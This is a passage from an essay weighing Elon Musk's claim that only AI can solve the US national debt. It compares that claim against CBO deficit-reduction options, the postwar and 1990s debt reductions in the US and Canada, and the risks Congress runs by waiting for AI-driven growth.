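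His regret about AI fits his theory of the debt better than his time at DOGE did. If only AI can prevent bankruptcy, any delay to AI caused by his work at DOGE has to be subtracted from the time the cuts gained. Four months of Musk's attention may have mattered a lot to his own companies, but their competitors kept working, so his absence probably delayed AI as a whole by very little. Still, the cuts gained only a few weeks, and a delay of the same length would have cancelled them out.

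## Whether anything other than AI could reduce the debt

Musk told Patel, "Nothing else will solve the national debt" (Fortune, 2026). This is arithmetically wrong. A permanent tax increase or spending cut worth 2.33 percent of GDP, starting in 2027, would hold debt in 2056 to 99 percent of GDP, about its current level, even if AI helped no more than CBO already assumes. Musk's claim is much harder to dismiss as a prediction that Congress won't make such a change.

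### The size of the adjustment

Auerbach and Gale's Brookings outlook puts that 2.33 percent of GDP at about $707 billion a year in today's economy, about twelve times the most generous estimate of what DOGE saves. Congress could cover it by collecting 27 percent more income tax, or by cutting all spending other than Social Security, Medicare and interest by a fifth. But American taxes at all levels of government come to about a quarter of GDP, compared with about a third in the average rich country, so the United States could raise the whole amount in taxes and still tax less than most of its peers.

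The true figure is now probably higher, because Auerbach and Gale's calculation includes revenue from the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. They estimate that losing half of all tariff revenue would widen the primary deficit by about 0.45 percent of GDP, raising the adjustment to about 2.8 percent. If interest rates stayed a percentage point above CBO's baseline, the adjustment would rise above 3 percent. If Congress made the temporary tax cuts permanent and maintained government services, it would be 3.43 percent, or about $1 trillion a year, even with the tariffs and CBO's interest rates.

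Politicians more often aim for a total deficit of 3 percent of GDP. If nominal GDP grows about 3.8 percent a year, as CBO projects, a deficit of that size would slowly lower the debt ratio. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *$10 Trillion to Get to 3% and Other Fiscal Goals* calculates that reaching this target gradually by 2036 would take about $10 trillion in deficit reduction over the decade. Congress would have to legislate about $8.5 trillion of that, and the rest would come from lower interest payments.

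### A package that adds up

The Congressional Budget Office's *Options for Reducing the Deficit* (2024) gives ten-year savings for 76 possible changes to taxes and spending. CBO expected GDP to total $352 trillion over the same ten years, according to ThinkAdvisor (2024), so 2.33 percent comes to $8.2 trillion. Seven of the options would be enough:

| Option | Savings, 2025–2034 (billions of dollars) | Share of GDP (%) |
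|---|---|---|
| 5 percent value-added tax on most goods and services | 3,380 | 0.96 |
| Social Security payroll tax on more of high earners' pay | 1,427 | 0.41 |
| Lower payments to private Medicare plans for members' health risks | 1,049 | 0.30 |
| Smaller tax breaks for employers' health insurance | 965 | 0.27 |
| Uniform Social Security benefit, unrelated to past earnings | 607 | 0.17 |
| Higher premiums for Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' bills | 510 | 0.14 |
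| Slower measure of inflation for raising benefits | 278 | 0.08 |
| Total | 8,216 | 2.33 |

A value-added tax is a sales tax that businesses pay at each stage of production. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation notes that a 5 percent tax would raise between $2.2 trillion and $3.4 trillion over ten years, depending on how much spending it covers. The higher figure is about $1,000 a year for each person in the country.

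The total is approximate because some of the options overlap and CBO finished its estimates in October 2024, before the 2025 tax law. The law most affects the estimate for an option not in the table, ending all itemized deductions. That would raise $3.4 trillion, according to Fox Business' *The federal deficit keeps growing and the Congressional Budget Office has solutions*, but CBO assumed that the 2017 tax cuts would expire and that many more people would then itemize. Congress has since made most of those cuts permanent, so this option would now raise much less. To cover most of the lost tariff revenue as well, Congress could add a 1 percent payroll tax, which would raise another $1.3 trillion and bring the package to 2.7 percent of GDP.

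Taxes make up 70 percent of the package and would be difficult to replace with spending cuts. The 44 spending options on CBO's list add up to about $8.5 trillion if Congress adopts the largest version of each, from capping Medicaid to retiring the F-22 fighter. Several options overlap, so the real total is well below the target. The list is not exhaustive, and Congress could make deeper cuts than CBO considered. Still, a plan that relied on spending cuts alone would have to go far beyond waste and reduce benefits that people expect.

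No single tax would be enough either. William McBride of the Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes, finds that a 5 percent value-added tax would delay the problem by only a few years, and argues that a lasting solution has to deal with the cost of Social Security and Medicare. The Joint Economic Committee estimates that its proposals on Medicare, international taxation and immigration would supply about 40 percent of the adjustment. It also warns that abrupt spending cuts can depress the economy, which is a good reason to phase in a package this large.

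### How the debt fell after 1946

Many economists have credited growth for the fall in the debt-to-GDP ratio from 106 percent in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. In *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, Acalin and Ball (2023) tested this by recalculating the debt year by year under different conditions. In one simulation, the government balances its primary budget every year. In another, it pays the interest rates investors would have demanded if the Federal Reserve had not held rates down until 1951 and inflation had surprised nobody. A third simulation combines the two, which leaves only the effect of the economy growing faster than those interest rates.

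In the combined simulation, debt still falls, but only to 74 percent of GDP. Comparing the simulations divides up the actual fall:

| Cause | Fall in the debt ratio, 1946–1974 (points) |
|---|---|
| Growth above normal interest rates | 32 |
| Primary surpluses | 17 |
| Controlled interest rates and surprise inflation | 28 |
| Surpluses and low rates reinforcing each other | 6 |
| Total | 83 |

The last cause arises because the government would have owed more without the surpluses, so normal interest rates would have cost it more. Acalin and Ball could not separate the effect of controlled interest rates from that of surprise inflation, because nobody surveyed long-term inflation expectations during the 1940s. They also had to estimate normal interest rates for that period from those of the following decade. Their estimate leaves out how a larger debt would have affected interest rates and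 growth, so 32 points may overstate growth's contribution.

This history suggests that ordinary growth is unlikely to be enough. From 1947 to 1979 the economy grew by an average of 3.5 percent a year after inflation, nearly double what CBO now expects, and normal real interest rates averaged 2.3 percent. Since 1980 those rates have averaged slightly more than growth. The history is much weaker evidence about the effects of 10 percent growth, which is far outside the range of the data.

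The postwar fall in the debt ratio also counts against Musk's claim that "nothing else" would work. More than half of the fall came from causes other than economic growth, although the country could not easily repeat all of them. Primary surpluses averaged 1.1 percent of GDP during the fall, whereas CBO projects a primary deficit of 2.6 percent for 2026. Surprise inflation would also reduce the debt less today. In 1951 the outstanding debt was 4.4 years old on average, and almost half of it was more than five years old. By 2022 the average age was 2.2 years, so inflation would have less old debt to erode.

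### The 1990s in Washington and Ottawa

The American surpluses of 1998 to 2001 are a closer precedent, because Congress produced them partly through ordinary legislation in peacetime. The surplus peaked at 2.3 percent of GDP in 2000, according to *A Look Back and Ahead at the Federal Budget* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026). *Democrats Have Options to Meet Fiscal Goals* (Shuppy and Moller, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, puts the savings that lawmakers found at 2.9 percent of GDP over the decade. That is more than the 2.33 percent needed under CBO's baseline and close to what the country probably needs now. Congress passed these savings in three packages, helped by a technology boom and the end of the Cold War.

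Canada started from a worse position than the United States had. Its federal deficit in the 1993–94 fiscal year was between 5 and 6 percent of GDP, similar to America's today, and in January 1995 the Wall Street Journal asked in an editorial whether the country was bankrupt. A month later, Finance Minister Paul Martin presented a budget with almost seven dollars of spending cuts for each dollar of new taxes. The government cut program spending by about a tenth in two years, before adjusting for inflation. It ran a surplus every year from 1997–98 through 2007–08, and federal debt fell from about two-thirds of GDP to roughly 30 percent by 2008.

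Canada also had help from falling interest rates, and from a weak currency and an American boom that lifted exports. Ottawa passed some of the cuts on to the provinces by reducing its payments to them. Canada's baby boomers were still working, whereas most American baby boomers have now retired. But growth from a new technology was not the main cause of Canada's debt reduction, and the voters who bore the cuts reelected the government in 1997.

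Martin's party had a majority in Parliament, so it could pass the budget alone, and one of the main opposition parties wanted faster cuts. An American president needs both chambers of Congress to pass a deficit package, and usually needs votes from some members who expect to lose their seats over it. The 1993 deficit package passed the House by two votes and the Senate by the vice president's tie-breaking vote, with no Republican support. Democrats lost both chambers a year later. President George H. W. Bush had agreed to higher taxes in 1990 after promising none, and he lost reelection in 1992.

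### Musk's case against Congress

Musk told Isaacson in October 2026 that almost nobody in power wants to cut spending, whether in the White House, either chamber of Congress or the courts, Stan reports. He named Senator Rand Paul as one of the few exceptions.

The best evidence for Musk's view is the 2025 tax law, which he opposed. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, many of them had campaigned against the debt, and DOGE had just spent months publicizing government waste. They still passed the law, though it adds trillions of dollars to deficits and Paul voted against it. The law is stronger evidence than Musk's experience at DOGE because it shows that Congress is also unwilling to raise taxes, and tax increases would have to make up most of any realistic deficit-reduction package.

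Neither party has changed course since. The President's budget for 2027 would leave debt at 121 percent of GDP in 2036 on CBO's assumptions, one percentage point higher than under current law, according to the American Action Forum. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in June that the deficit as a share of GDP could fall to "something with a three in front of it" by the end of Trump's term. But the administration's own budget shows deficits above 5 percent of GDP through 2029, according to Beecher Local's *Bessent backs 3% deficit goal despite 5% budget forecasts* (2026). House Democrats' plans for the next Congress could cost more than $4 trillion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *“First 100 Days” Agenda Could Cost More Than $4 Trillion* (2026).

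Brookings also cites statistical research by Auerbach and Danny Yagan, who found that when projected deficits rose between 1984 and 2003, Congress passed laws that undid a significant share of the increase. Over the next 20 years, this response disappeared completely.

### What could make Congress act

One explanation for the change is that Congress had little reason to act. The Center for American Progress says lawmakers and experts took comfort from small primary deficits and from interest rates that were low compared with growth. Primary deficits are no longer small, and interest rates are no longer low compared with growth. If high interest rates made Congress careful in the 1980s and 1990s, they could do so again.

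So far, politicians have responded to higher interest rates with more promises than laws. Iowa PBS's *A Tipping Point in the U.S. Deficit?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government's borrowing costs reached their highest level since 2007. They have risen further since. Senators have introduced a bill to create a fiscal commission. Fortune (2026) reported that Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, has warned that a bond crisis is becoming more likely because politicians won't change their behavior until markets force them to. If he is right, Congress will eventually act, but late and at greater cost.

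Congress also faces a deadline, because CBO expects Social Security's retirement fund to run out in 2032. When Social Security had almost run out of money in 1983, Congress agreed to bring forward tax increases, tax some benefits and gradually raise the retirement age. Shuppy and Moller estimate that making the retirement fund solvent would close 57 percent of the gap to a deficit of 3 percent of GDP. The deadline will force Congress to make a choice, but not necessarily a good one, since it could simply borrow to pay full benefits, as CBO's baseline assumes.

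Musk is probably right that Congress won't reduce the debt in the next year or two. But a debt crisis may be decades away, and his claim that nothing else can work would hold only if Congress ignored every rise in interest rates and every deadline until then. Congress has behaved that way for about 20 years, but borrowing was cheap for most of that time, so its record is a poor guide to what lawmakers will do when interest takes a quarter of federal revenue.

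### The opposite "only"

Some of Musk's critics also see only one solution. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, another Third Way memo, conclude that "tough policy decisions, not technological advancements, are the only path" to sustainable finances. They combine Penn Wharton's forecast for AI with CBO's rules for how growth affects the budget, and find that AI would lower federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035, about a twentieth of the savings needed.

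Their conclusion depends on Penn Wharton's forecast, which is among the lowest available. If real growth rose to 5 percent and interest rates did not rise with it, the debt ratio would fall without any change in the law. It is reasonable to doubt that technology will achieve this, but the word "only" in their conclusion rules it out entirely. Third Way's own figures are less absolute, since a month later Shuppy and Moller counted on AI for 15 percent of the improvement needed to reach a 3 percent deficit.

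A weaker claim, that an AI boom would make it politically easier to reduce the debt, is more defensible because refusing new spending is less difficult than cutting benefits or raising taxes. Even with growth, lowering the debt would require political restraint. Elmendorf, one of Dynan's co-authors, told The Center Square that AI can improve the budget "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", but he neither expects nor recommends such inaction.

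### Sharing the work between AI and Congress

Growth and legislation can each do part of the job. Auerbach and Gale's targets make it possible to estimate how much. Permanent savings of 0.77 percent of GDP lower debt in 2056 by 25 points, and savings of 2.33 percent lower it by 76, so each 1 percent of GDP is worth about 33 points. Applying this to the scenarios from Dynan and her colleagues gives a rough idea of what would be left for Congress to do:

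| Extra TFP growth from AI | Debt in 2056 without new laws (% of GDP) | Adjustment to hold debt at 99% (% of GDP) | In today's economy (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 2.3 | $707 billion |
| Half a point, and Congress lets all spending keep pace with GDP | 166 | 2.1 | $620 billion |
| Half a point, shared by everyone | 136 | 1.1 | $340 billion |
| One point, all to owners of capital | 126 | 0.8 | $250 billion |
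| One point, to the top fifth from work and capital | 81 | None | None |

In the second row, AI makes the country richer but barely changes the adjustment Congress has to make. In the third row, AI halves the adjustment, and a narrow value-added tax and the payroll tax on high earners would nearly cover the rest. Musk and Third Way would both be partly right in this scenario, which is plausible and needs much less growth than Musk predicts.

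Shuppy and Moller propose combining AI with a solvent Social Security fund and the repeal of the parts of the 2025 law that mainly benefit wealthy households. The repeal would close 34 percent of the gap to a 3 percent deficit, and AI would close 15 percent. Together, the three would slightly exceed the ten-year total, although the deficit in the final year would still be a little above the target. The plan leaves no money for new programs or for extending the temporary tax cuts, both of which Congress is likely to want.

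### The danger of waiting for AI

Hope of fast growth could also persuade Congress to put off the decision. Auerbach and Gale estimate that starting in 2032 instead of 2027 would raise the necessary tax increases or spending cuts from 2.33 to 2.82 percent of GDP. In today's economy, the difference is about $150 billion a year until 2056.

Optimistic assumptions already make it seem safe to delay action on the debt. The American Action Forum reports that, on the administration's own assumptions, the President's 2027 budget would bring debt down to 94 percent of GDP in 2036. Anyone who believes that figure has little reason to vote for higher taxes. Elmendorf would assume a larger boost from AI than CBO does, but he sees no sign that Congress is considering how AI could affect taxes and spending.

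Congress has counted on an economic boom before. In 2000, after three years of budget surpluses, CBO projected another $5.6 trillion in surpluses over ten years and expected the government to pay off all its public debt by 2006, according to Auerbach and Gale. Instead, the debt was larger in 2006 than in 2000.

Raising taxes unnecessarily would be easier to correct than waiting too long. If Congress raised taxes now and AI then brought rapid growth, it could lower them again, and it has rarely had difficulty cutting taxes. If it waited for AI and the growth didn't come, it would need larger tax increases or spending cuts, at a time when the population was older and interest rates were probably higher. Congress could limit the risk of taxing unnecessarily by writing the reversal into the law. For example, a tax increase could end once the debt ratio had fallen for three years in a row, so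 it would not last long if Musk's forecast is right.
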